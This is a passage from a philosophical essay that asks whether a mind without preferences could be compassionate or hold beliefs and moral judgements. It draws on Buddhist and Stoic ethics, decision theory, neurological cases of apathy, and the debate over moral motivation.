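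Neither problem helps the speaker, because a bodhisattva who suffers when others suffer clearly isn't neutral about how they fare. But her case shows that the Buddhist sense of craving needs a narrower definition. By the definition used so far, her wish for others' relief would be a craving, because she is distressed when it is frustrated. Buddhists deny that it is one, because craving in their sense also requires concern for oneself. A person could therefore give up craving completely and still have preferences whose frustration distresses them.

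### What Buddhist teachers say about preferences

Buddhist teachers today disagree about whether giving up preferences is the goal. In *Does the Buddha Still Have Preferences*, an interview with Dharma Realm Buddhist University, Professor Doug Powers gives two answers. In terms of karma, or how actions and habits shape a life, Buddhist practice consists of replacing bad preferences with good ones, such as a preference for generosity. He counts meditating and wanting not to suffer as preferences too. In terms of *samādhi*, or stillness of mind, preferences fade as the mind becomes quieter and stops finding one thing more interesting than another.

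Powers thinks stillness may free a meditator from her preferences for a moment, a session or even half a year, but that almost everyone is very unlikely to keep this up long enough to escape them for good. He also calls it a big mistake to think preferences are inherently bad.

He uses "preference" to mean an opinion about whether something is enjoyable or causes suffering, which is close to liking or disliking it. He contrasts it with discernment, which is seeing clearly what is going on, and he thinks people discern more as they prefer less. A football referee who supports neither team may see a foul more accurately than the fans. But the referee still wants to get the decision right, and seeing a foul clearly doesn't by itself make anyone want to stop it.

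Powers also says that bodhisattvas get rid of their own preferences so that they can engage with other people's. This suggests that a mind with no preferences of its own could help others by acting on theirs. The starving prefer to eat, so such a mind would press the famine button for them. If it is only following a procedure, like the clerk who pays pensions, there is little reason to call it compassionate. If it presses the button because the starving matter to it, then it ranks their eating above their going hungry. Powers probably means that bodhisattvas give up self-centred preferences, which take up most people's attention. They could do that and still rank some outcomes for other people above others.

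The meditation teacher Daniel Ingram is hostile to the ideal. In *The No-Preference Models*, from his book *Mastering the Core Teachings of the Buddha*, he ridicules the idea that an awakened person would react the same way to excrement and caviar, or to having his legs chopped off and keeping them. He thinks that people who adopt the ideal put up with situations they ought to change, stay silent about abuse and injustice, and deny tastes they actually have, which makes them bitter and heartless. In *The Equanimity Models*, from the same book, he discusses the story of a monk who smiled contentedly as he crossed a battlefield covered with dead warriors. Ingram finds something inhuman in a person who can react only with tranquillity, though he doesn't think the scene is impossible or necessarily bad. He thinks equanimity lets other states come and go, without pushing or pulling at them, rather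 than replacing them.

Ingram mostly complains about what happens to people who imitate the ideal. A student who pretends not to mind injustice may well become bitter, but he has preferences and is hiding them, so we can learn little from his bitterness about a mind that has none. Ingram's claim that these models are the opposite of models of awakening based on love, which involve a great appreciation for beings, bears directly on the argument.

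*Caring Without Clinging* (2009), a talk published on the website of the American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu, answers the question about the Buddha more directly than Powers does. According to the talk, the Buddha liked some things and disliked others. He disliked it when students listened to his teaching but didn't follow it, and liked it when they followed it and gained awakening, but he didn't let either feeling overwhelm his mind. So this Buddha preferred that his students succeed but no longer needed them to. The talk compares such need to feeding on people, and suggests that someone who clings to others is afraid to let them be free.

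The philosopher Monique Wonderly (2016) draws a similar distinction without relying on Buddhism. She treats caring about someone and what she calls "security-based attachment" as related but distinct ways in which a person can matter to us. If she is right, we could lose our attachment to someone and still care about them.

### Selecting health without craving it

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Everything else is "indifferent", including health, money and life itself. The Stoics still ranked some indifferent things above others, so a wise person has more preferences than this might suggest. Nobody has reason to care whether the number of hairs on his head is odd or even. But health suits human nature and is a "preferred indifferent", which a wise person will select over sickness as long as he can do so without acting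 badly.

Suppose two women catch the same dangerous infection and take the same antibiotics. One craves health. She lies awake and tries to bribe a nurse to move her up the queue for a specialist. If the drugs fail, she thinks her life is ruined. The other selects health as a Stoic would. She takes every pill on time, but gives up her appointment to someone sicker. If the drugs fail, she doesn't think she has lost anything good, since she behaved well throughout. Before the results came in, both would have said they would rather recover. They rank the outcomes the same way, but differ in what they would do to recover and in how they react if they don't.

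Cicero reports a Stoic comparison with archery. An archer does everything he can to shoot straight, and his real aim is to shoot well. Hitting the target is something to select but not to desire. A gust of wind can make a good shot miss, but the archer still aims at the target.

The early Stoic Aristo of Chios rejected preferred indifferents and held that among things that are neither virtue nor vice, none is worth more than another. His critics replied that wisdom would then have no function, because people exercise it largely by choosing between things like health and sickness. Even Aristo ranked virtue above vice, so he wasn't defending a mind without preferences.

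The Stoics also taught acceptance of fate. Chrysippus, the third head of the school, said that he would go on choosing what suits his nature as long as he didn't know what was coming, but that if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would even want to be ill. Learning his fate would reverse his ranking of health and illness, but he would still have one. If he faced the famine button, he wouldn't know that the famine was fated to continue, so he would have the usual reason to end it.

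It is doubtful that the Stoic sage is compassionate. The Stoics classed pity as a kind of distress that rests on a mistake, and Seneca said that a wise man will help people who are weeping without weeping himself. The sage doesn't believe that anything bad, strictly speaking, has happened to the starving, because he thinks only vice is bad and hunger isn't vice. He therefore doesn't make one of the judgements that Nussbaum considers part of compassion, but he still ranks their being fed above their starving. So he isn't the example the speaker needs, which is someone who thinks the famine is terrible but ranks no outcome above another.

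Stoics and Buddhists also distrust attachment for different reasons. *Detachment in Buddhist Ethics* describes three dangers: attachment can cause overwhelming emotion, threaten a person's agency when it is unstable, and damage our relations with the people we are attached to. The first two shaped Stoic ideas of detachment. The paper draws on Buddhist texts for a model that mainly addresses the third, which it calls the danger of not loving well. Someone who gives up attachment in order to love people better is not trying to stop caring what happens to them.

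### Attachment and loss

Street's *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss* (2016) uses partly Buddhist ideas to defend the objectivity of ethics. She begins with the fact that each of us will eventually lose everyone and everything we love. The "problem of attachment and loss" is how to live in full awareness of this without anxiety or depression, and without resorting to forgetfulness, denial or numbness. "Attachment" here covers whatever a person loves, so it includes more than craving.

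Street wants to show that ethics can be objective without mysterious moral facts, and on her theory of value the argument has to start from agents themselves. She explores the idea that every agent necessarily faces the problem of attachment and loss, because every agent is attached to something. A miser dreads losing his money and a mother dreads losing her son, but Street suggests that the best solution may be the same for everyone and may involve looking at the world ethically. If so, even the miser's own attachments would give him a reason to take up an ethical outlook.

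She calls her remarks about this last step speculative, but a talk she gave at Bates College hints at how it might go. According to The Bates Student's *Street Explains the Difference Between “Me” and “Not Me”*, she drew on meditative traditions that emphasise how thin the separation is between oneself and others. A person who saw the separation as thin might care about more than what is hers, and so might not lose everything she cares about when she loses what she has. The miser could reply that he would rather buy a better safe and distract himself from the thought of loss. To answer him, Street has to show that an ethical outlook deals with loss better than distraction does, by his standards as well as hers.

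A mind without preferences would escape the problem. It wouldn't prefer keeping anything to losing it, so nothing could be a loss from its point of view. This counts against the claim that every agent faces the problem, unless such a mind isn't an agent. But it doesn't help the speaker, because Street is looking for a way to live with loss without becoming numb. If she succeeds, people can go on loving what they will lose, and they will presumably still prefer to keep it.

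### The sages who rank nothing

| Sage | Ranks some states above others? | Compassionate? |
|---|---|---|
| The Buddha in *Caring Without Clinging* | Yes: his students' awakening above their failure | Yes |
| Panaïoti's bodhisattva | Yes: others' relief above their suffering | Yes, boundlessly |
| The Stoic sage | Yes: health above sickness, and virtue above both | Helps others, but without pity |
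| Powers's meditator in deep stillness | Little or nothing, while the stillness lasts | Powers doesn't credit the stillness itself with compassion |
| The mind in the *Xinxin Ming*, taken literally | No | The poem doesn't mention it |
| The ideal that Ingram attacks | No | No, according to Ingram |

An article in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle comes closest to describing a mind that is compassionate and ranks nothing. It presents equanimity as engaging fully with an experience without wanting it to stay the same or change. In this account, equanimity can be an intense emotion that accepts and even celebrates what is happening instead of turning it into something that "I" prefer. The article gives lovingkindness as an example and says that people can feel compassion in the same way.

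Not wanting one's own experience to change is a sensible instruction for someone sitting with an aching knee. Applied to the famine, it would mean not wanting the starving to eat, and perhaps celebrating their hunger. The article avoids this by describing lovingkindness as caring deeply for another person's well-being without wanting that person for oneself, as a lover or a proud parent might. Such care excludes the wish to possess the person but still includes preferring that they be well, so the compassionate person in the article has a preference.

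## Whether a mind without any preferences is possible

The sages who care about other people all seem to have preferences, which raises the question of whether any mind could have none. If no mind could, the objector's conclusion would be true only because there are no such minds, just as "no married bachelor is happy" is true only because there are no married bachelors. The speaker would also be describing something impossible.

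Philosophers have mostly discussed minds without preferences in connection with belief, not ethics. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk gazing across a valley. He believes that Mount Everest stands on the other side and that K2 does not, but there is no point in asking him to bet on it, because he "is indifferent among all things". They also mention a chronic apathetic, who might reach the same condition without religious training. Taken literally, this description means that the monk ranks all things as equal, so there are no two things he fails to compare.

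Eriksson and Hájek use the monk against theories that define a person's degrees of belief by her preferences. They argue that if a monk without preferences is conceivable, then being confident of something can't consist in preferring some bets to others. The speaker also has reason to hope they are right, because the mind at the famine button has to understand that people are starving, and it couldn't believe that if belief required preferences.

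### Beliefs and bets

A degree of belief is how confident someone is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, explains how theorists connect it with preferences. Suppose Sally would rather have a dollar than nothing, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and $0 if it doesn't. The bet is worth less to her than a certain dollar and more than nothing, and the more confident she is of rain, the closer its value comes to that of the dollar. If U is how much an option is worth to her, P is her degree of belief and p is the claim that it will rain, expected utility theory gives:

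U(bet) = P(p) × U($1) + (1 − P(p)) × U($0)

Solving for P(p) gives what Elliott calls the betting formula:

P(p) = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

If U($1) = 1, U($0) = 0 and Sally values the bet at 2/3, then P(p) = (2/3 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 2/3. So we can work out that she is two-thirds confident of rain without asking her how likely she thinks it is.

This doesn't work for the monk. Suppose every outcome has a utility of 5 for him. The bet also has a utility of 5, whether he is certain of rain or sunshine, so the formula gives (5 − 5) / (5 − 5), or 0/0, which is undefined. Watching him choose doesn't reveal his beliefs either, because every option is equally good to him and any belief would permit the same choices. The formula couldn't measure the beliefs of a mind with gaps everywhere either, since that mind would have no utilities to put into it.

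### Why decision theorists assume a preference

The founders of decision theory avoided this problem by assuming that it never arises. Savage openly postulated that the person prefers at least one consequence to another. In Frank Ramsey's theory, published in 1931, the assumption is less obvious. Ramsey begins with a proposition that the agent believes to degree 1/2 and doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. To check that she believes it to degree 1/2, we find two prizes that she ranks differently, such as a holiday and a day at the office. We offer her the holiday on heads and the office on tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent between these gambles, she thinks heads and tails equally likely. But someone who ranked the prizes equally would be indifferent even if she knew that the coin had two heads, so Ramsey has to require a strict preference between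 them.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 includes a condition that some proposition is good and its denial bad, which again excludes the monk.

These assumptions limit only what bets can measure, so the monk may still have beliefs. According to Elliott, Savage understood that his postulates described an idealised rational person, and that ordinary people could violate them and still have degrees of belief.

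A common objection is that the monk can't be indifferent to everything, because even he would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks that arguing about this is a distraction, because people with ordinary preferences raise the same problem. A simple example, which is not Elliott's, is a woman who prefers $1 to $0 and can bet only on whether it will rain. She prefers the bet that pays on rain to the one that pays on sunshine. She would rank all the options the same way whether she was 60 percent or 90 percent confident of rain, so her ranking doesn't determine how confident she is. Theorists can make preferences determine beliefs exactly, but only with very strong assumptions, such as that the agent ranks bets on uncountably many possible states of the world.

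### What the monk refutes

Elliott accepts that if the monk is possible, a person's preferences at a given time don't always settle what she believes at that time. But he doubts that many people ever thought they did. Ramsey called a degree of belief a causal property of the belief, meaning that it helps to produce preferences and isn't made of them. Peter Walley, who later defended the betting approach, required only that beliefs be able to influence behaviour and allowed that there may be more to them.

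Elliott proposes asking what someone would prefer if her desires were different. He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who are indifferent to everything and have different beliefs. Suppose Zee is 90 percent confident of rain and Zed is 10 percent confident. If both came to want money without changing their beliefs, they would value a bet on rain differently.

| | Confidence in rain | Value of the bet when $1 and $0 are both worth 0 | Value of the bet when $1 is worth 1 and $0 is worth 0 |
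|---|---|---|---|
| Zee | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Zed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The monks would stop being indifferent only if their desires changed. New information, such as the evening forecast, might change how confident they are, but they would still be indifferent to every bet.

To show how this could fix the contents of a mind, Elliott describes Robo, a robot with a semi-transparent body and two compartments in his head, labelled "bel" and "des". Their states together determine what he does. Different combinations often produce the same behaviour, so we can't infer his beliefs from what he does. But we can work out what he would do if "bel" stayed as it is and "des" went through all its possible states. Elliott argues that if Robo's design follows something like expected utility theory, no two sets of beliefs would produce the same pattern of behaviour across all those states. We could therefore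 identify Robo's beliefs even if the current state of "des" made him indifferent to everything.

On this view, the Zen monk is possible even though beliefs are closely tied to preferences. Elliott finds no obvious contradiction in the description of the monk, but he doesn't claim to have proved that such a mind is possible. He isn't sure that anyone can imagine one in full detail.

### Whether beliefs need desires to work with

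Many philosophers are functionalists about belief, which means they think a state is a belief because of what it does. A driver who believes the bridge is out will turn around if he wants to get home, and speed up if he wants to wreck his car. If he had no desires, the belief wouldn't make him do anything. Elliott would not call a state a belief if it had no such connection to preferences. His example is a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one. We say the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to give more weight to how a state guides action than to how well it fits the evidence.

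Beliefs do more than guide preferences. David Christensen points out that an athlete may perform badly because he isn't confident of success, and that someone may come off well socially because she is confident that people will like her. Elliott accepts this and suggests a toy model in which a state gets points for each role it fills and needs 4 points to count as a belief. If guiding preferences is worth 3 points and two other roles are worth 2 and 1, a state that doesn't guide preferences can get at most 3, so it is never a belief. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on them. If each role were worth 2 points, a state could count as a belief without guiding preferences. Elliott's main argument for giving preferences the most weight is that nothing else explains so well why we can measure confidence on a numerical scale. That argument is less persuasive to someone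 who cares only about whether the monk believes that Everest is there.

Interpretationists make a similar connection from an interpreter's point of view. They think a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation of her would assign. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis proposed two main principles for finding this interpretation. As Elliott explains them, Rationalisation favours beliefs and desires that make sense of what the person does. Charity favours beliefs that are reasonable given her evidence, and basic desires that make sense for the kind of being she is and the life she has lived.

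Rationalisation can't pick out the monk's beliefs, because whatever he does is, by his own standards, at least as good as anything else he could have done. We could interpret anyone as being this indifferent. A woman sprinting for a train, for example, might care about nothing and just happen to be running. Charity excludes this interpretation, because it is reasonable to suppose that a human being with a job and a family wants to catch her train. But the monk has been cold and hungry too, so Charity also favours attributing ordinary desires to him. Read this way, Lewis's method makes it hard for any human being to count as having no preferences.

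Even if an interpreter accepts that the monk is indifferent, it may be unclear what the monk believes. Elliott notes that an interpretationist could say there is no fact about which of several sets of beliefs the monk has. The more plausible response is to rely on Charity and give him the beliefs his evidence supports. This would explain why he believes in Everest, which he can see, but it wouldn't distinguish Zee from Zed if they had the same evidence and reacted to it differently.

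Lewis later changed his view in a way that allows the monk to have beliefs. He decided we should interpret a type of brain state by what it does in typical members of a species, then apply that interpretation to everyone, including "madmen" in whom the state does something unusual. If the monk has a brain state that leads most people to bet on Everest, that state is a belief about Everest in him too.

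A functionalist can more easily attribute beliefs to a mind that has lost its preferences than to one that never had any. A woman who wanted things for fifty years and then stopped still has the states that used to guide her, and other people have the same states and still act on them. A mind that is the only one of its kind and has never preferred anything might have an inner record of how many people are starving, but a tree's rings also record wet and dry years, and the tree doesn't believe that last summer was dry. To count the mind's record as a belief, a functionalist needs to say what the record would do if the mind wanted something.

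A mind without any preferences may be possible if it has the mechanisms for wanting things and they happen to be set to indifference, as in Robo. If it has no such mechanisms, nothing about the mind settles what it would do if it wanted something. So if functionalists are right, the stipulation that the mind at the button understands the famine is easier to accept for a mind that has lost its preferences or could acquire some than for one that can't rank anything by worth.

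Not everyone thinks minds are essentially guides to action. In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to be it. A creature that could only see and hear would qualify, even if it wanted nothing and did nothing. But the definition doesn't establish that such a creature would have beliefs, and Strawson describes the definition as an intuition, not the result of an argument.

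### Wanting without being able to act

Strawson also imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that take a deep interest in the local weather (quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018). They have thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't move and have no dispositions to behave in any way. Strawson uses them to argue that wanting something doesn't require any tendency to act.

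The Zen monk could walk down the valley but doesn't prefer to, whereas a Weather Watcher may long for rain but can't do anything about it. If preferences were dispositions to choose, as Samuelson defines them, the Weather Watcher would have none. That seems wrong, since the Weather Watcher cares very much whether it rains.

One could reply that the Weather Watcher has a disposition to act, because it would do something about the drought if it could. Strawson answers that the conditions for triggering a disposition can't include turning the thing that has it into an agent. Milligan (2007) gives an example in *Whimsical Desires*. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals in his body isn't, even though it would applaud if someone organised it into a copy of him.

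Milligan adds an example that involves ordinary people. A man's friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is really water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants the substance to be water for his friend's sake. His desire seems real even though he can't do anything to make it so and may not even be frustrated enough to gaze wistfully at the night sky.

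If desires aren't dispositions to act, it's less clear what the monk lacks. Strawson thinks wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that a disposition to act isn't the core of wanting, but says Strawson gives little argument for the connection with pleasure. If Strawson is right, the monk's peacefulness may be a sign that he has preferences after all. Someone who enjoys the view presumably likes it, and if he likes it more than he would like a toothache, he isn't indifferent among all things. To have no preferences, the monk would have to feel neither pleasure nor pain, or not mind which he felt.

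The Weather Watchers example also shows why it is hard to tell from behaviour that a mind has no preferences. Someone who sits motionless all day may want nothing, or may want a great deal but be unable to act.

### Whether thinking requires preferences

Perhaps a mind can't think at all unless it prefers something, such as believing truths to believing falsehoods. Eriksson and Hájek note that the Stoics they discuss alongside the monk still valued truth. If every thinker valued truth, a monk without preferences would be impossible. We could then measure any thinker's beliefs by offering bets with knowledge as the prize, such as the answer to a puzzle if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

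Having beliefs doesn't seem to require wanting them to be true. A woman who hears her husband lying on the telephone comes to believe that he is lying, even if she would rather not know. Perhaps a mind without preferences could form all its beliefs this way, automatically responding to evidence.

Long inquiries are harder to explain without preferences. A detective has to decide whether to interview the neighbour or check the bank records, and has to keep going when the first lead fails. Each choice seems to involve preferring one line of inquiry to another, because she prefers solving the case to leaving it unsolved.

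In another work, Strawson argues that surprisingly little thinking consists of actions. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) explains that, for Strawson, we don't intentionally control the results of thinking, such as judgements and creative ideas. In his view, apart from acts of will, all we do is prepare our minds to receive thoughts, and he calls this preparation "catalysis". For example, a mathematician can concentrate on a problem, but she can't choose to have the idea that solves it.

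If Strawson is right, a mind without preferences could have ideas, but something would still have to get it to concentrate. That could be a question from someone else, or habit, as when a schoolboy doing long division goes on to the next digit without preferring it to anything else. Habit works less well when no procedure determines the next step. A mind investigating a theft could judge that bank records were more likely than other evidence to identify the thief, since a judgement about likelihood isn't a preference. But if it reliably followed the more promising lead, we would begin to suspect that it wanted to find the thief.

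Thinking itself doesn't appear to require preferences, although doing original research over months probably does, unless someone else supplies the questions. The mind at the famine button wouldn't need to do original research, because somebody could tell it how many people are starving and what the button does.

### Patients who want almost nothing

Neurologists have described people who come close to having no preferences. Their condition, called auto-activation deficit, athymhormia or loss of psychic self-activation, typically follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. An early case report, *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), describes a healthy young man who developed a brain disease after a wasp sting. He had compulsions, but with a "mental vacuum" in place of the usual anxiety and doubt. In *Pure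 psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) reported three patients who had normal intellectual abilities but did hardly anything unless someone stimulated them.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes, among other patients, a retired police officer of 64 who became completely inactive within a few weeks. He made no plans and showed no concern for himself or his relatives, but said he was neither sad nor anxious. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. He was fully conscious and knew where he was, and he did moderately badly only on tests of frontal lobe function.

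A 60-year-old university professor, who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and good food, changed just as suddenly. In seven years of visits to his neurologist, he never started a conversation. He would sit in silence until the first question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said nothing: "no idea, no question, no thought at all." He kept up some of his teaching as a routine.

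The same article retells the case of a young woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning for a short rest. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she lay under a beach umbrella, stayed there as its shadow moved away from her, and got badly sunburnt. If the Zen monk's critics are right that anyone would rather avoid a kick in the shins, she presumably preferred not to burn, but that preference didn't make her move a few feet.

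According to Medical Xpress (2013), these patients can often do mathematics, sing a song or recall memories when prompted, though they may have no spontaneous thoughts when left alone. But they do seem to have some spontaneous mental activity. According to Popular Science's *Where Do Dreams Come From?*, researchers asked 13 patients and 13 healthy people to keep dream diaries. Four of the patients reported dreams, which were shorter and less bizarre than those of the healthy group.

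The patients are good evidence that people can keep their beliefs and much of their intelligence after losing most of their motivation. This fits Lewis's later view, on which they are unusual members of a species whose beliefs normally guide action. The patients are much weaker evidence that a mind like the monk's is possible. The monk contemplates the valley without anyone asking him to, but in several of the patients, spontaneous thought seems to have stopped along with spontaneous wanting. Wanting may normally keep thought going, or the injury may have damaged both at once.

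Another case shows how hard it is to separate these effects. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a coma, he didn't speak or start any activity on his own, and he reported complete mental emptiness. He knew he was ill but didn't complain about it unprompted. Fifteen months after the overdose, he scored 99 on an abstract reasoning test where the average is 100, but he did badly on tests of memory and on working out rules for sorting cards. By the third year, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 percent, and he was choosing films to watch, shopping regularly and dreaming again. His planning and card sorting were still poor.

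The professor, too, had failed a card-sorting test that required him to discover the rules by trial and error. He didn't find even the first rule in 50 attempts. The brain damage may impair this kind of search directly, rather than by removing the desire to know anything, since LD still had difficulty with such tests after his motivation had largely returned.

### Whether any preference remains

Neurologists disagree about what the patients have lost. One possibility is that nothing seems worthwhile to them any more. In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) used eye-movement tasks to test a severely apathetic patient with basal ganglia damage, and found that he was insensitive to rewards. Dopamine treatment reversed this. The police officer's indifference to what he ate also suggests he had lost preferences,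 not only the energy to act on them.

Alternatively, the patients may still value things but be unable to act on their values, which is how *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes auto-activation deficit. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* attributes a similar view to the neurologists Levy and Dubois, who think the damage leaves a patient's emotional response to a situation intact but weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it. If so, the patients have more in common with the Weather Watchers than with the monk. Some people with other brain injuries certainly do. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients with adynamia, a lack of drive, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but can't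 get started.

Self-reports from patients with auto-activation deficit don't settle whether they lack preferences. "Mental emptiness" describes what is going through someone's mind, and people have many preferences that they aren't thinking about. A man who is thinking of nothing may still prefer that his daughter be alive, and might say so if his doctor asked. LD said that he had no feelings but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation. His doctors never managed to provoke any, but most situations in a clinic are less intense than, for example, a famine.

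The patients' behaviour is equally ambiguous. One patient felt an "absolute necessity" to go on counting until he reached a multiple of nine. This looks like a preference for finishing the count, but it could be a compulsion that involves no ranking, like the need to sneeze. A patient who does a sum correctly on request needn't prefer the right answer to a wrong one, since the question may simply trigger a skill he learned at school.

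The professor is the most interesting case for the speaker. He said that he did things "just because I ought to", without any liking or enthusiasm, that he ate only on principle, and that he had to force himself to get up in the morning. He may have kept a weak preference for doing what he ought to do, strong enough to get him to a board meeting but not to make him speak there. Or he may have kept only the judgement that he ought to go, which together with routine was enough to get him there.

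## Judging something good without preferring it

The professor who did things only because he ought to may have judged that he should go to a meeting without preferring to go. If people can do that, a mind could judge it good for the famine to end without preferring that it end. Otherwise, the speaker's position is weaker than the objector first claimed, because a mind without preferences couldn't judge anything to be good.

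Philosophers have mostly debated a related question, whether someone can judge an act right without being motivated to do it. Someone can have a preference without any motivation to act on it. A Weather Watcher, for example, prefers rain but has no disposition to bring it about. So a person who judges the famine's end good but isn't motivated to act may still prefer it. But someone who has any desire to press the famine button, rather than pressing it out of habit, ranks pressing above not pressing in at least one respect, and in this case there is no other respect. So if the judgement guarantees motivation, it also guarantees a preference here.

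### Smith's puzzle

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith set out three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, quotes them in full. In short:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about objective matters of fact.
2. Someone who judges it right to do something is motivated to do it, other things being equal.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are distinct, so having a belief never guarantees having a desire.

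Suppose a woman judges that she ought to return a lost wallet. The first claim implies that she has a belief, the second that this belief gives her some motivation to return it, and the third that this motivation requires a desire, which no belief can guarantee. The third claim comes from David Hume. The driver who believes the bridge is out illustrates it, since what he does depends on what he wants.

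Some philosophers reject the first claim and say that a moral judgement expresses a desire or a similar attitude. If they are right, a mind with no such attitudes would make no moral judgements.

Others drop the second claim. They think that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have a relevant desire, such as to do what is right or to relieve suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) reports David Brink's suggestion that moral motivation could be widespread and predictable without being necessary, because sympathy runs deep in human psychology. On this view, a mind with no sympathy and no wish to do right could judge the famine's end good without wanting the famine to end.

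A third group thinks that beliefs can motivate people without a prior desire. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) gives them a good example. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, and is sensible and fair-minded. Meane is none of these things but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to override your desire to appoint Neiss.

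Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others are cold. You enjoy the thought of having Neiss down the corridor, whereas your desire to hire the best candidate gives you no such pleasure, but it is still a desire and can still move you. This distinction offers another explanation of what the speaker means, since someone who has lost all her warm desires may sincerely say that she has no preferences. If she still votes for Meane because he is the better candidate, she ranks one appointment above the other, which is all the objector requires.

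Smith keeps all three claims by qualifying the second. He thinks judging an act right is roughly believing that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. A person can believe this without wanting to do the act, but she is then irrational by her own standards. Belief and desire remain distinct, and a rational person who makes the judgement has both. Sinhababu thinks this solution relies on too weak a version of the third claim. Hume held that reasoning only finds ways to satisfy desires that people already have, whereas Smith allows a person to reason from beliefs alone to a new desire.

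Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still considers the puzzle central to metaethics, but he has given up part of his solution. The earlier book relied on the idea that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. He now thinks that its approach to a theory of value fails, and he starts instead from the idea that an agent is something that can know what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it. A mind without preferences can know what the world is like but shows no sign of being able to satisfy desires, so it is doubtful that his new argument applies to it.

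All of this assumes that beliefs and desires are clearly different. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. Smith turned this into a definition. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose her to bring p about.

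Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, find exceptions for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting this as soon as they start losing. The definition would work better if it replaced the perception that not-p with the belief that not-p, but then it would use belief to explain what a belief is. These problems make it harder to describe a mind that has all the beliefs about value and none of the desires, since nobody has a satisfactory test for telling the two states apart. They don't show that beliefs and desires are the same thing.

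### How close the connection might be

Internalists think moral judgement is necessarily connected to motivation, while externalists think the connection is contingent. Smith's main argument for internalism concerns people who change their minds. In one example, Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, and internalism explains why, since her new judgement brings new motivation with it.

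An externalist can say that Jones wanted to do the right thing all along and has changed her mind about what it is. Smith calls such a desire a "fetish". He argues that a good person cares directly about justice or the welfare of her family, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a person can care about both. Someone may first help a neighbour out of a general desire to be moral, and then come to care about the neighbour directly.

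*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson et al., 2011) describes how internalists have weakened their claim in response to apparent exceptions. The main versions of the claim have very different consequences for a mind without preferences.

| View | Claim | A mind without preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Anyone who judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it | Cannot make such judgements |
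| Conditional internalism | The same, but only for people who are psychologically normal, practically rational or morally perceptive | Can make them, but is abnormal, irrational or partly blind to what they are about |
| Community-level internalism | A belief counts as a moral judgement only if such beliefs motivate people in the believer's community | Can make them in a community that cares |
| Externalism | Judgement and motivation often go together but need not | Can make them, and may be perfectly rational |

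Even if strong internalism is true, people can fail to do what they judge right. A man who thinks he ought to visit his aunt may stay at home because he is more strongly motivated to watch the football. Strong internalism requires only that he have some motivation to visit her.

The conditional version of internalism is more plausible, but its condition is hard to specify. If "practically rational" just means being motivated to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition and uninformative about moral judgement. "Psychologically normal" avoids this problem but is hard to apply to a mind without preferences. Depression is a departure from how human beings usually work, but a mind of a kind whose members all lacked preferences would be working as usual for its kind. It is unclear whether the condition should compare such a mind with its own kind or with us.

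Community-level internalism comes from comparing two people who both say that a life of service is good. One used to live by this but now cares only about herself. It seems natural to say that she has kept her opinion but lost her motivation. The other has never cared about anyone else, and people are less willing to believe that he really holds the opinion. They are even less willing to believe that a whole community makes moral judgements if it uses "right" and "wrong" as we do but its members have never been moved by them. Some internalists conclude that a judgement needs only a background of motivation, which can come from the person's own past or from other people.

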